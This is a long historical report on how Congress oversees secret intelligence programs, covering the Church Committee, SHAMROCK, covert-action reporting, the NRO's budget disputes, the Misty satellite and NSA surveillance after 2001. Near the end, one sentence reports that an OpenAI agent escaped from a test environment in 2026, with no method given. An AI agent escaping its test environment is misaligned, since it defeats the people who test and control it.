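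The bills would also have required the attorney general to report each use of the privilege to congressional committees. These reports would have helped show how often claims succeed, which is hard to judge from published court opinions because some disputes end in sealed orders or settlements. Neither bill became law. The Bush administration opposed the first, partly because it thought judges should defer to officials about harm to national security.

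Some judges share that view. Elsea and Liu describe the "mosaic theory," which holds that an adversary can combine harmless-looking details to work out a secret, and that judges are not equipped to see which details matter. A judge who accepts this theory will be reluctant to release even a document with the sensitive passages blacked out.

The A-12 case offers some support for this view. Both sides had experienced lawyers, some with unusually high access, and they still let secrets into public filings for a month. The disclosures came from depositions rather than a judge's private reading, but they show that litigation can spread secrets by accident. Scalia also noticed that the privilege claims themselves suggested the government had other stealth programs it had never acknowledged, because it kept claiming privilege after it gave the companies access to the F-117A and B-2 programs.

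These are reasons for careful procedures, and they apply less to a judge reading a document alone than to lawyers questioning a witness. The State Secrets Protection Act would have let judges appoint a special master or independent adviser with a security clearance to explain the technical issues. But an independent adviser may be hard to find for a very secret technology. In the 1990s, many of the people who understood stealth well enough to advise a court on the A-12 worked for the Air Force, which was claiming the privilege, or for Northrop, which built the B-2 and competed with the companies that were suing.

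## The Church Committee and the permanent intelligence committees

The plaintiffs in the B-29 and A-12 lawsuits knew that secrecy had harmed them. From 1945 to 1975 the government also copied telegrams sent abroad from the United States, but the senders did not know and so could not sue. A Senate investigation uncovered the copying in 1975. Congress then created a permanent intelligence committee in each chamber, and these two committees still do most of the legislative oversight of spying and its technology.

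### Oversight before 1975

Two Senate subcommittees, one from the Armed Services Committee and one from Appropriations, were supposed to oversee the CIA. They rarely met, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). When they did, usually only the chair and the CIA director attended, and nobody kept a record. Congress had a stronger model in the same years in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had its own experts and a legal right to information.

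Mike Mansfield, a new senator from Montana, proposed a similar joint committee for the CIA in 1953. He tried again in 1955 with 35 cosponsors, but the senior members who controlled the existing oversight of the agency opposed him together. Leverett Saltonstall said he had heard as much about the CIA as was wise, and Richard Russell did not trust his colleagues with secrets. The Senate rejected the plan 59 to 27 in 1956, and ten of Mansfield's cosponsors voted against it.

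Disclosures by journalists and former officials eventually led Congress to investigate the intelligence agencies. In 1970 a former intelligence officer revealed that the Army was spying on civilians, and the Watergate inquiry found that President Nixon's aides had used the CIA to obstruct the FBI. In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had run a large surveillance operation against antiwar activists inside the United States, which its charter forbade. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a temporary investigating committee, and Frank Church of Idaho became its chairman.

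### The Church Committee's inquiry

The Church Committee had up to 150 staff members. In 16 months they interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents, according to the Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. President Gerald Ford had promised to cooperate. The agencies were often slow, but they handed over material that no outsider had seen before. The most useful was the "family jewels," the CIA's compilation of misdeeds reported by its own employees.

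The committee held most hearings in private but televised a few, including those on a CIA store of biological agents and the FBI's long campaign to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups. In its final report, it made 96 recommendations and concluded that intelligence agencies had undermined citizens' rights mainly because nobody had applied the Constitution's checks to them. It did not blame any single party or president. John Tower, the senior Republican, accepted that there had been excesses but warned against restricting the president too much. Some critics dismissed the inquiry as publicity for Church, who began running for president in March 1976.

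Church was especially worried about interception technology. In August 1975 he said on television that it could "make tyranny total in America" and that every agency that had it needed proper supervision, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). He was referring mainly to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

### SHAMROCK and MINARET

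The committee assigned two young investigators to the NSA, one of them a 30-year-old lawyer named L. Britt Snider. Snider's *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* describes how they began with almost nothing. The Senate committees that funded the agency each had one aide cleared to see NSA information, and neither aide had heard of anything that might need investigating. Retired employees complained about parking spaces. The agency's polite briefings taught the investigators about its mission but gave them no leads.

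In May 1975 the committee received the CIA's "family jewels", which mentioned the NSA twice in roughly 800 pages. According to one entry, the CIA had given the NSA an office in New York for copying telegrams. According to the other, the CIA had asked the NSA to monitor certain antiwar activists. The NSA did not answer Snider's first questions for weeks, and then offered to brief only Church and Tower, who could never find a time when both were free. The briefing came in late August, after a leak to the New York Times had made the general allegation public.

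The Army started the telegram program, SHAMROCK, in 1945 as an extension of wartime censorship. Three companies, RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International, supplied copies of international telegrams without payment. By the 1960s the companies stored their traffic on magnetic tape, and a courier carried copies from New York to NSA headquarters in Maryland every day. Computers then searched the copies for messages of intelligence interest. The secretary of defense ended the program in May 1975, while the committee was investigating.

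The NSA's briefer told Snider that, in practice, nobody looked at telegrams sent by Americans. But Louis Tordella, the agency's recently retired deputy director, said that the NSA had sometimes used Americans' names to select their messages. The agency code-named this watch list operation MINARET. It began in the early 1960s with travel to Cuba and threats against the president, and expanded in 1967 to people involved in antiwar and civil rights protests. At its height in 1973, the list held the names of 600 Americans. The operation ended that fall after the attorney general questioned whether it was legal.

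Snider could correct the first briefing only because he found a second witness who knew more and was willing to talk. The Defense Department didn't produce the best documents until March and April 1976, when the committee had nearly finished. Those documents showed that the companies had worried from the start about breaking the law and had repeatedly sought promises that nobody would prosecute them.

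The documents also showed that a few legislators had heard about the arrangement long before. In 1948 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, privately explained the companies' position to the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees and asked for an amendment that would legalize the arrangement. The amendment never reached a vote because the Defense Department did not want senators to discuss it on the floor, and SHAMROCK continued without it for 27 more years.

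Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, appealed to the Church Committee in person not to publish its report on SHAMROCK, and above all not to name the companies. The committee voted largely along party lines to publish it, and Church read the report in public on November 6, 1975. Snider had opposed naming the companies because he feared that others would stop helping the government. He later concluded that cooperation had survived and that the NSA had become "especially scrupulous" about Americans' communications. He wrote this in 1999, before the surveillance programs the NSA began after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

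### The permanent committees and their statutes

The Senate created its permanent Select Committee on Intelligence on May 19, 1976, by a vote of 72 to 22 (Kaiser, 1978, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The committee had 15 members, eight of them from the four committees that already dealt with intelligence. Members could serve no more than eight years because reformers feared that long-serving members would become apologists for the agencies. Within the Senate, the committee had sole jurisdiction over the CIA's budget and legislation, but it shared jurisdiction over military intelligence and the FBI with older committees. The House created its own intelligence committee in 1977.

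The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required presidents to report covert actions to several congressional committees. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 replaced it and limited those reports to the two intelligence committees (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The 1980 act also let the president notify a smaller group in exceptional cases.

The 1980 law did not prevent the Reagan administration from secretly selling weapons to Iran in 1985 and 1986. The committees learned of the sales after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Congress responded with tighter rules, but President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the first version in 1990. He objected partly because officials might have to report sensitive early conversations with foreign governments. The committees' chairmen had already written to him that they did not intend to require this, according to a Senate Intelligence Committee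 report. A revised version became law in August 1991 and, with later amendments, still governs covert action.

### What agencies must report

The president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, a standard Congress first wrote for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The duty covers significant activities that an agency has planned but not begun. The committees cannot veto an activity, and an agency does not need their approval to proceed. The law also allows officials to report with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters, a phrase they can cite when they want to withhold details.

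Covert action, which has stricter rules, is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. It excludes ordinary spying, diplomacy and traditional military operations. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours of the president's decision. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part. It cannot approve something that has already happened or authorize a violation of the Constitution or a statute.

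The president has three ways of reporting a finding:

| Form of notice | Who receives it | When | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Both full committees | Before the action begins | None beyond the finding |
| Limited | The Gang of Eight | Before the action begins | "Extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests"; written reasons |
| Delayed | Both full committees | "In a timely fashion" | A statement of why there was no earlier notice |

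The Gang of Eight consists of the chairs and senior minority members of both intelligence committees and the party leaders of both chambers. In 2010 Congress made it harder to exclude the other committee members indefinitely. The president must now tell them that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. Every 180 days, the president must either give all members access or explain again in writing why the limit is still essential. The White House must also record which legislators it told and when.

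The Gang of Eight arrangement is an improvement on 1944, when seven congressional leaders learned about the atomic bomb and nothing required the War Department to return to them. But the eight still have nobody to help them question a technical briefing, because by custom they attend without aides. They can object privately to the president but cannot discuss the matter with the committee members who would have to vote on the money.

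The statute permits the limited form of notice only for covert action. The development of a new spying technology falls under the general duty to inform the full committees, although the Bush administration restricted early briefings on the NSA's post-2001 surveillance to a handful of leaders. What else the general duty covers is less clear, because the U.S. Code (2015) includes covert actions and financial intelligence in "intelligence activities" but does not fully define the term. An agency could argue that testing a commercial product, even in secret, is not an intelligence activity.

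### Money, disclosure and whistleblowers

Every year the two committees write an intelligence authorization bill and put the secret amounts in a classified annex. An intelligence agency may spend money on an activity only if Congress has specifically authorized it, with limited exceptions for reserves and transfers that require notice. It may not spend anything on an activity for which Congress has denied funds.

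This gives the committees strong formal control over secret programs, but they only authorize spending. The appropriations committees provide the money in a separate defense bill. Congress passed no intelligence authorization for fiscal years 2006 through 2009, and the agencies kept operating because the appropriations acts declared the money authorized.

Committee members who object to a secret program can also try to make it public. Church's committee could do this by majority vote, but the permanent Senate committee must first give the president five days to object. The president must object personally and in writing, and certify that the danger of disclosure outweighs any public interest in it. If the committee then refers the question to the whole Senate, the senators debate it in closed session and may approve the disclosure, refuse it or return the decision to the committee. According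 to a 1976 U.S. Senate report on the new committee, a senator who skips these steps risks an ethics investigation. As of 1999, Snider knew of no case except SHAMROCK in which a committee had published information over a president's objection.

Agency employees can bring information to the committees only through a prescribed process. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor must first take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal investigator. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly after notifying the agency head and getting instructions for doing so securely.

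This route failed in 2019, after the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged credible a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The law gave control over the complaint to the acting director of national intelligence, who served at the president's pleasure. He withheld it on the Justice Department's advice that it did not concern an intelligence activity. The committees learned of the complaint when the inspector general wrote to them himself, and they received it about two weeks later.

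### The case that oversight is weak

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional." It thought the two intelligence committees lacked power, influence and lasting expertise. It proposed either reviving the joint committee model or having one committee in each chamber both authorize and appropriate intelligence spending. It also wanted small committees, with perhaps seven or nine members from each chamber, serving without term limits.

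Congress adopted the easier parts of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations on intelligence oversight. The Senate abolished the eight-year limit on serving on its intelligence committee and let the committee hold hearings on nominees for senior intelligence posts, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). Neither chamber gave a single committee the power to both authorize and appropriate intelligence spending. The House set up a panel in 2007 to connect its intelligence and appropriations committees, then disbanded it four years later. The Senate provided for an intelligence appropriations subcommittee in 2004 but still has not put it into operation.

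The political scientist Amy Zegart thinks that legislators have reasons to leave this system weak. In 2011 Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, compared the intelligence committees with others in Congress:

| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings, 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Senate bills considered per year, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161 |
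| Senate members serving ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30% |
| House members serving ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 5% | Armed Services 32% |
| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15% | Armed Services up 59% |

The number of bills is a poor measure of an intelligence committee's work, because most of that work goes into one large authorization bill a year. The figures on staff and experience are stronger evidence of weak oversight. The Senate committee had 40 full-time staff in 1977 and 34 in 2007, although the intelligence budget had grown enormously. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had worked for an intelligence agency. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took about half of an eight-year term.

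Zegart attributes these gaps to electoral incentives. A representative from a farming district gains votes by mastering farm policy, and farm groups will supply information for free. Few organized interest groups focus on intelligence, and members cannot tell voters what they have done. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that "no member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on the committee. Limits on committee service suited members who wanted to move on to assignments that would help them more with voters at home.

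Secrecy also helps agencies use one committee to get around another. Former members of the House committee testified that intelligence officials regularly bypassed them and went to a few appropriators, who had little time to check what they heard. In fiscal 2010 the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of more than $600 billion, or about $91 billion per staff member. Kit Bond, then the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman, said the subcommittee usually went through the entire intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

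Zegart argues that oversight would improve little even if the executive branch told Congress everything, because members would not know what to ask. SHAMROCK supports this only in part. The two chairmen who heard about it in 1948 did nothing to stop it, but the investigators in 1975 had time, staff and subpoena power and still made no progress until someone gave them a document. Expertise helps a committee question a program it has heard of, but is much less useful for finding one that an agency has hidden.

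### The defense of private oversight

Defenders of the committees reply that the best oversight is invisible. An official who expects angry questions in a closed hearing may abandon a bad idea before anyone proposes it, and a committee aide's private remark about next year's budget can achieve more than a hearing. Zegart accepts that such influence can be powerful and that her figures cannot measure it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, some people also see a benefit in the overlapping committees that the 9/11 Commission disliked, because they let more legislators learn about secret programs.

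There is some evidence for this view. An aide told Zegart in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs over the previous five years, with support from both parties, and that two had been canceled. Voters would not have known about the objections or the cancellations. But the aide added that the programs had received money for longer than they should have, and the third had still not been canceled.

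It is hard to give the committees much credit for successes that nobody can examine. This kind of influence also depends on officials expecting the committees to find out what they are doing. It would not have restrained anyone running SHAMROCK, because the aides responsible for the NSA's budget did not know the program existed.

### The committees in 2025 and 2026

Notification has become more partisan. In June 2025 the Trump administration alerted Republican leaders before it bombed nuclear sites in Iran, while Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, learned of the attack afterward. The covert action rules protect the minority party by listing its leaders by office among those to be notified, but they did not apply because the bombing was an open military operation. A president who informs Congress voluntarily can choose whom to call.

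In June 2026 Trump appointed Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. An acting appointment needs no confirmation, so the Senate committee had no nomination hearing at which to question him. In August the House committee's Republican and Democratic leaders jointly published their review of the 9/11 reforms. They agreed that overclassification persists and that authorizers and appropriators still work too separately. Given that review, The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion article by someone who helped write the 2004 intelligence reforms, is too sweeping about the House committee when it describes Congress as absent.

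The review also warns that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out more destructive attacks. Its 20 recommendations include more money for technology units inside the intelligence agencies and security training for members and cleared aides in every new Congress, but none would add technical experts to the committee's own staff. A larger staff would carry some security risk. In 2026, someone reportedly offered an aide on another House committee $10,000 for information about policy. But a few more AI specialists would add little to the risk already posed by the thousands of people who know agency secrets.

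Members have meanwhile sought information about AI through meetings and briefings. In July 2026 Warner was due to meet the heads of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, days after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*. In September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful models, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Schumer belongs to the Gang of Eight, but its notification rules cover covert action, which does not include testing AI models. Some Republicans also wanted more oversight, and ten days later Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for it, Gold (2026) reported in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*.

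Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026 (Curlee, 2026, *After Good Faith*), so they will choose the committees' chairs in January 2027. The new chairs will be able to set hearings and press for documents with majority support. They will still depend on the appropriators to withhold money and on the agencies for most of what they know.

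## Secret satellites, special access programs and the black budget

By the end of 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee had twice voted unanimously to cancel a secret spy satellite, but Congress had funded it anyway. The committee's members knew what the satellite was for, what it might cost and why independent reviewers doubted it. They were far better informed than the seven leaders who approved the hidden wartime funds for the atomic bomb, but the program continued for another two and a half years.

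The satellite belonged to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which buys and operates the country's spy satellites. Congress had acted much faster against the NRO in the mid-1990s, over an expensive headquarters and billions of unspent dollars.

### What the Pentagon must report

Congress wrote the main reporting rules for the Pentagon's special access programs in 1987. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense must tell the defense committees by March 1 each year how much money these programs need. For each program, the secretary must provide a brief description, the main milestones, the cost in every past year and the expected cost for several years ahead.

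Another report, due on February 1, covers new programs. In it, the secretary must justify the extra secrecy and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission, which helps legislators notice duplication. Since 1991 the Pentagon has also had to notify the committees and wait 30 days before starting a special access program. The committees have no formal veto, but they can use that time to object or threaten the program's funding.

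The "defense committees" are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber, along with the defense subcommittees of the Appropriations committees. The term does not include the intelligence committees.

The secretary can leave information out of the reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. Programs treated this way are known as "waived." The secretary must then give the missing information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, at most a dozen people. The statute does not require a written account, so an oral briefing can satisfy it. A legislator who only hears about a program has no document to show an expert, and so is not much better placed than House Speaker Sam Rayburn was in 1944. But the waiver does not cover the 30-day rule, so on a literal reading, before a waived program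 starts, the full committees must still be told that it exists.

It is unclear whether the two annual reports are still mandatory. A note in the Code lists them among reports that Congress had scheduled to end on December 31, 2021, but the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* still contained the March requirement in August 2026. Some agencies outside the Pentagon face a stricter rule, published by GovInfo, that bars them from spending any money on a covered program until the agency's head has briefed congressional leaders.

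### The headquarters in Virginia

The government created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in 1961 and did not admit that it existed until September 1992. Its secretive practices came from the U-2 spy plane program, which the CIA funded in the 1950s with money it did not have to account for. According to the NRO's own history, *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001), the CIA official in charge mailed the first check to a Lockheed manager's home in a plain envelope. Fewer than 350 people knew about the plane before the Soviet Union shot one down in 1960.

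By the late 1980s the NRO's offices were spread across the country and often competed with each other. The Senate Intelligence Committee pressed the agency to bring them together. In 1990 the NRO bought land in Chantilly, Virginia, using the contractor Rockwell as cover, and began building the next year. *Westfields* (Moreno, 2015), an article in the agency's journal, recounts that NRO director Martin Faga wrote 22 letters to congressional committees about the project.

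The committees therefore knew about the building, but the senators did not know its full cost. In November 1992 officials gave Senate aides no total, only a cost of $175 per square foot, which works out to about $186 million for 1.06 million square feet. When the committee's auditors asked for the budget in the spring of 1994, they received a chart showing $347 million. By the time President Clinton declassified the project that August, the figure had fallen to $310 million. At a hearing published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), the committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, remarked on the sudden saving of $37 million and wondered whether the agency could find another $50 million.

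The committee found the problem through a routine survey and perhaps some luck. In 1993, DeConcini and John Warner, the vice chairman, had asked their staff to review all the intelligence agencies' facilities. According to a magazine account that Moreno cites, a Senate aide noticed the construction in January 1994 on the way to the airport.

The NRO had put the cost of the building in the "base" part of its budget, which paid for existing operations, instead of listing it as a new item. Its officials said this was normal, because an office building does not add to the country's ability to gather intelligence. Warner complained that they had "buried" the money, although Congress had said that land and buildings needed its prior approval.

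The House Intelligence Committee took the agency's side. Its chairman, Dan Glickman, rejected the charge of deception in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *No Intent Found to Deceive Congress on Virginia Facility* (1994). Another member accused the senators of neglecting their committee work. A joint Defense Department and CIA team also found no intent to mislead Congress and considered the cost per square foot reasonable. But it concluded that the agency had ignored budget guidelines that would have made the project more visible, and that the building had room for at least 500 more people.

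The joint team's account seems the fairest. The NRO disclosed the project in pieces, and the Senate committee failed to put them together. DeConcini partly conceded this when he said the committee should have asked more questions. Faga had expected trouble over the building. He later said that legislators did not know what billions of dollars for satellites meant, but "they all think they understand real estate."

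Congress responded within weeks. The Senate debated an amendment to withhold $50 million until the executive branch had reviewed the project and to cap its cost at $310 million (Congressional Record, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995*, 1994). Congress also required a separate budget line for any intelligence construction project costing more than $750,000.

### Billions left unspent

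Questions about the headquarters led to questions about the agency's accounts. In 1995 the Senate committee learned that the NRO had accumulated a large unspent sum, which one Senate aide called a "pot of gold." Congressional staff believed that some of it had helped pay for the headquarters, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. The estimate of the unspent money rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion after a fuller review of the records.

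The NRO's program offices had been carrying money forward from one year to the next. Some was held in case of delays, and some was left over from canceled programs and overestimated costs. This was legal, and some reserve made sense for satellites that took years to build. But each office kept its own accounts, and because of the secrecy between offices, nobody at headquarters, including the director, knew how much money the agency had.

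The Department of Defense and CIA Inspectors General's *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996) concluded that the NRO's former inspector general had not overseen the agency effectively and had not consistently checked whether managers carried out earlier recommendations. The inspectors left the unspent money to a separate audit.

Congress took back $1.2 billion from the budget of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) and moved another $820 million to peacekeeping in Bosnia. The secretary of defense and the CIA director fired the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy, Jimmie Hill, The Spokesman-Review reported in 1996. Bob Kerrey, by then the Senate committee's vice chairman, said nobody had lost or misspent any money. The Pentagon's head of acquisition thought Congress might have cut too much, according to Aviation Week's *Depletion of NRO's budget may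 have gone too far, Kaminski says*.

Legislators could deal with both problems without understanding satellites. They could compare a building with other buildings, and they could see that an agency with billions of unspent dollars did not need all the money it was requesting. Appropriators also had little reason to protect the agency, because they could spend the money they took from it elsewhere.

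Laurie, the NRO's own historian, writes that the agency had become a model of financial management by 1999, which may be generous. In November 2000 a commission led by Kerrey and Porter Goss, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, nevertheless recommended a new satellite office that would work in complete secrecy and be exempt from many procurement rules. Kerrey had seen the earlier problems firsthand, but he worried more that openness and tight budgets were making the agency slow and cautious.

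### The stealth satellite

In 1983 the Reagan administration decided to build satellites that the Soviet Union would struggle to track and therefore to attack. The space shuttle *Atlantis* released the first one, code-named Misty, in March 1990, according to Jeffrey Richelson's *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (National Security Archive, 2004). CIA analysts had predicted that Soviet radars and cameras would probably not be able to track it. Because the program was so secret, its engineers did not consult the Naval Research Laboratory, whose tracking experts might have disagreed. Four civilian observers in Europe and Canada soon worked out the satellite's orbit, though they lost sight of it that November.

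Richelson says a second satellite followed in 1999. The dispute in Congress was over the next generation, whose projected cost rose from $5 billion to nearly $9.5 billion. In the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004), Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued against the program without naming it. He said independent reviewers had found that it would not fill a major gap in intelligence. He also said that adversaries had changed in ways that weakened the original reason for building it, and that other satellites could do similar work at far less cost and risk.

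The program's supporters also had a reasonable case. Countries that know when a satellite will pass overhead can hide what they are doing, and a satellite they cannot find is harder to shoot down. Chinese anti-satellite tests later strengthened the second argument.

### How the program kept its money

The Senate Intelligence Committee can only authorize spending, and the appropriations committees provide the money. A program is supposed to need approval from both, but the appropriators have more power. They can leave a program with no money to spend, and they can fund one the authorizers rejected by declaring it authorized in their own bill. An agency whose program is rejected by the authorizers can therefore still save it by persuading the appropriators.

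Misty had even broader support, including from both appropriations committees and the House Intelligence Committee. The Senate Intelligence Committee had voted to cancel the program, but its members were outnumbered when the two chambers negotiated the final authorization bill for fiscal 2005. Wyden, who served on the committee, explained that the administration had requested the money and the appropriators had already provided it. The final bill authorized the program.

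Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, called an unnamed program "totally unjustified and very wasteful" on the Senate floor on December 8, 2004, and said he could not discuss it there. Security officials had approved his statement in advance. He and three other Democrats, Wyden, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, refused to sign the negotiators' report. Wyden urged other senators to visit the committee for a briefing, and Rockefeller said he would probably ask for a closed session of the Senate if the program returned the next year.

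Reporters identified the program within days. According to *Fight Over Secret Satellite Program Is Revived* (Starks, 2007), an unnamed agency asked the Justice Department to investigate the leak, and Republican leaders considered disciplining the senators. This response was harsh, since the speech had not named the program and security officials had cleared it.

The companies building the satellite could explain its advantages to appropriators in detail, but Rockefeller could not tell voters in West Virginia what he wanted to cancel. Steven Aftergood, who published the newsletter *Secrecy News*, told Starks that contractors who profit from a secret program are cleared to know about it, while outside critics are not.

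### The cancellation in 2007

The House Intelligence Committee turned against the program in 2007 under a new chairman, Silvestre Reyes, and moved money away from it. In June, Mike McConnell, director of national intelligence since February, told a conference on workplace diversity that he had just killed a multibillion-dollar program. He would not name it, but the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fox News, confirmed that it was the new Misty. John Murtha, who chaired the House defense appropriations subcommittee, was annoyed that McConnell had briefed members on the decision in a secure room and then mentioned it in public.

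McConnell gave no reason. Heather Wilson, a senior Republican on the House committee, said that most of those involved had reached the same conclusion at about the same time because of the program's cost, schedule and performance. Executive officials made the final decision, as they had with the A-12 stealth aircraft.

The Senate committee probably deserves some credit. Its members had been raising concerns since about 2000 and kept doing so after they lost, and the program lost an important ally when the House committee reversed its position. But seven years is a long time to pay for a satellite that well-informed legislators think is unnecessary. Wilson said the government could reuse some of the technology, so not all the money was wasted, but she declined to give details. Peter Hoekstra, the House committee's top Republican, was not sure the program was over, because its supporters in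 Congress could still revive it in a later bill.

### What voters can see of the budget

Voters had no way to join the argument over Misty's cost, and they could not get the figures through the courts. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court had refused to let a taxpayer sue for the CIA's secret accounts. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that taxpayers may sometimes challenge how Congress uses its power to tax and spend, but that Richardson was objecting to how the CIA reported its spending. Burger added that Richardson could still make his case in politics and at the polls, though this was little help to voters who could not see the accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* reports that other lawsuits seeking intelligence spending figures also failed.

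The government released the total intelligence budget for 1997, $26.6 billion, and a similar figure for 1998, but then stopped. In 2007 Congress required the director of national intelligence to publish the total every year. The first figure under that law was $43.5 billion, for fiscal 2007. For fiscal 2024 the government reported $76.5 billion, plus $29.8 billion for military intelligence, which it counts separately.

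These totals show roughly how fast spending is growing, although the Congressional Research Service warned that officials can move military programs into or out of the intelligence budget. They do not show what any one program costs. Voters could not have learned from the 2007 total that Misty existed, or that the Senate Intelligence Committee had spent years trying to cancel it.

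## National Security Agency surveillance after 2001

After the Church Committee exposed SHAMROCK, a program that copied international telegrams, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a special court to approve most electronic spying inside the United States. By 2001 the NSA therefore answered to judges as well as to the intelligence committees, unlike any spy satellite program. Over the next twelve years, the NSA first intercepted communications without seeking the court's approval, then began collecting Americans' phone records in 2006 with the court's permission.

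### The president's program

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept messages entering or leaving the country without a court order if it had a reasonable basis to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. His authorization also covered other activities, including the bulk collection of phone and internet records, which the government did not describe publicly for years. Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which Congress ordered from the inspectors general of five agencies. Senior officials told the inspectors general that the process for getting court orders was too slow for the threat the country faced.

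The White House decided who could know about the NSA's interception of communications. On October 25, 2001, its officials and Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, briefed the senior members of the two intelligence committees: Nancy Pelosi, Porter Goss, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby. The NSA gave 17 briefings to legislators and their staff in the four years before the New York Times revealed the interception in December 2005, and about 32 more in the next thirteen months.

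From January 2002 to January 2006, the presiding judge, first Royce Lamberth and then Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the program.

One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the opinions defending the program, and his supervisor did not know about them. Yoo argued that FISA did not restrict the president in wartime. He did not mention FISA's wartime provision, which allows warrantless surveillance for only 15 days after Congress declares war, or the leading Supreme Court case on the limits of presidential power in wartime. Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, two lawyers who took over the subject in 2003, noticed these gaps and concluded that the law did not support parts of the program. In March 2004 the White House renewed the program without the department's approval, and Bush agreed to changes only after several senior officials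 considered resigning.

Yoo's omissions were mistakes that a competent lawyer could find by comparing the opinions with the statute. The legislators briefed on the program in its first two years had no lawyer with them who could do so.

### Rockefeller's letter

Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat since January 2003, attended a briefing on July 17 of that year with Hayden, CIA director George Tenet and the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts. The same day he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand. Media Matters (2006) published part of the letter, in which he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney." Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. He was not allowed to discuss the briefing even with other senators on his committee, according to Talking Points Memo.

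Rockefeller also wrote that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to search large databases for signs of terrorism. That project was public and widely criticized, and Congress cut off its funding two months later. Some of the research continued under the classified budget. Because the NSA's program was secret, nobody in Congress could start a similar public debate about it.

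The reporter James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied to Rockefeller's letter, according to a timeline published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Rockefeller kept a copy and released it in December 2005, after the press had revealed the program. Roberts accused Rockefeller of "feigning helplessness," saying in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005) that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch.

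Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have held up nominations or kept writing letters. But when Rockefeller attacked the stealth satellite program on the Senate floor in 2004, he had the support of independent reviews and his whole committee. His only basis for challenging the surveillance program was what officials had told him in a closed room, and he had already said that he could not judge the program.

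### The surveillance court and bulk phone records

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of eleven federal trial judges, whom the chief justice selects for terms of up to seven years. The government presents its applications without an opposing party, and the court's orders are classified. The government can appeal if a judge denies an application, but a person under surveillance almost never learns of the order and so cannot appeal it.

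The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. The 11 rejections do not include applications that the government withdrew or rewrote after judges objected. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, reported that about 24 percent of applications over three months in 2013 had changed substantially during review.

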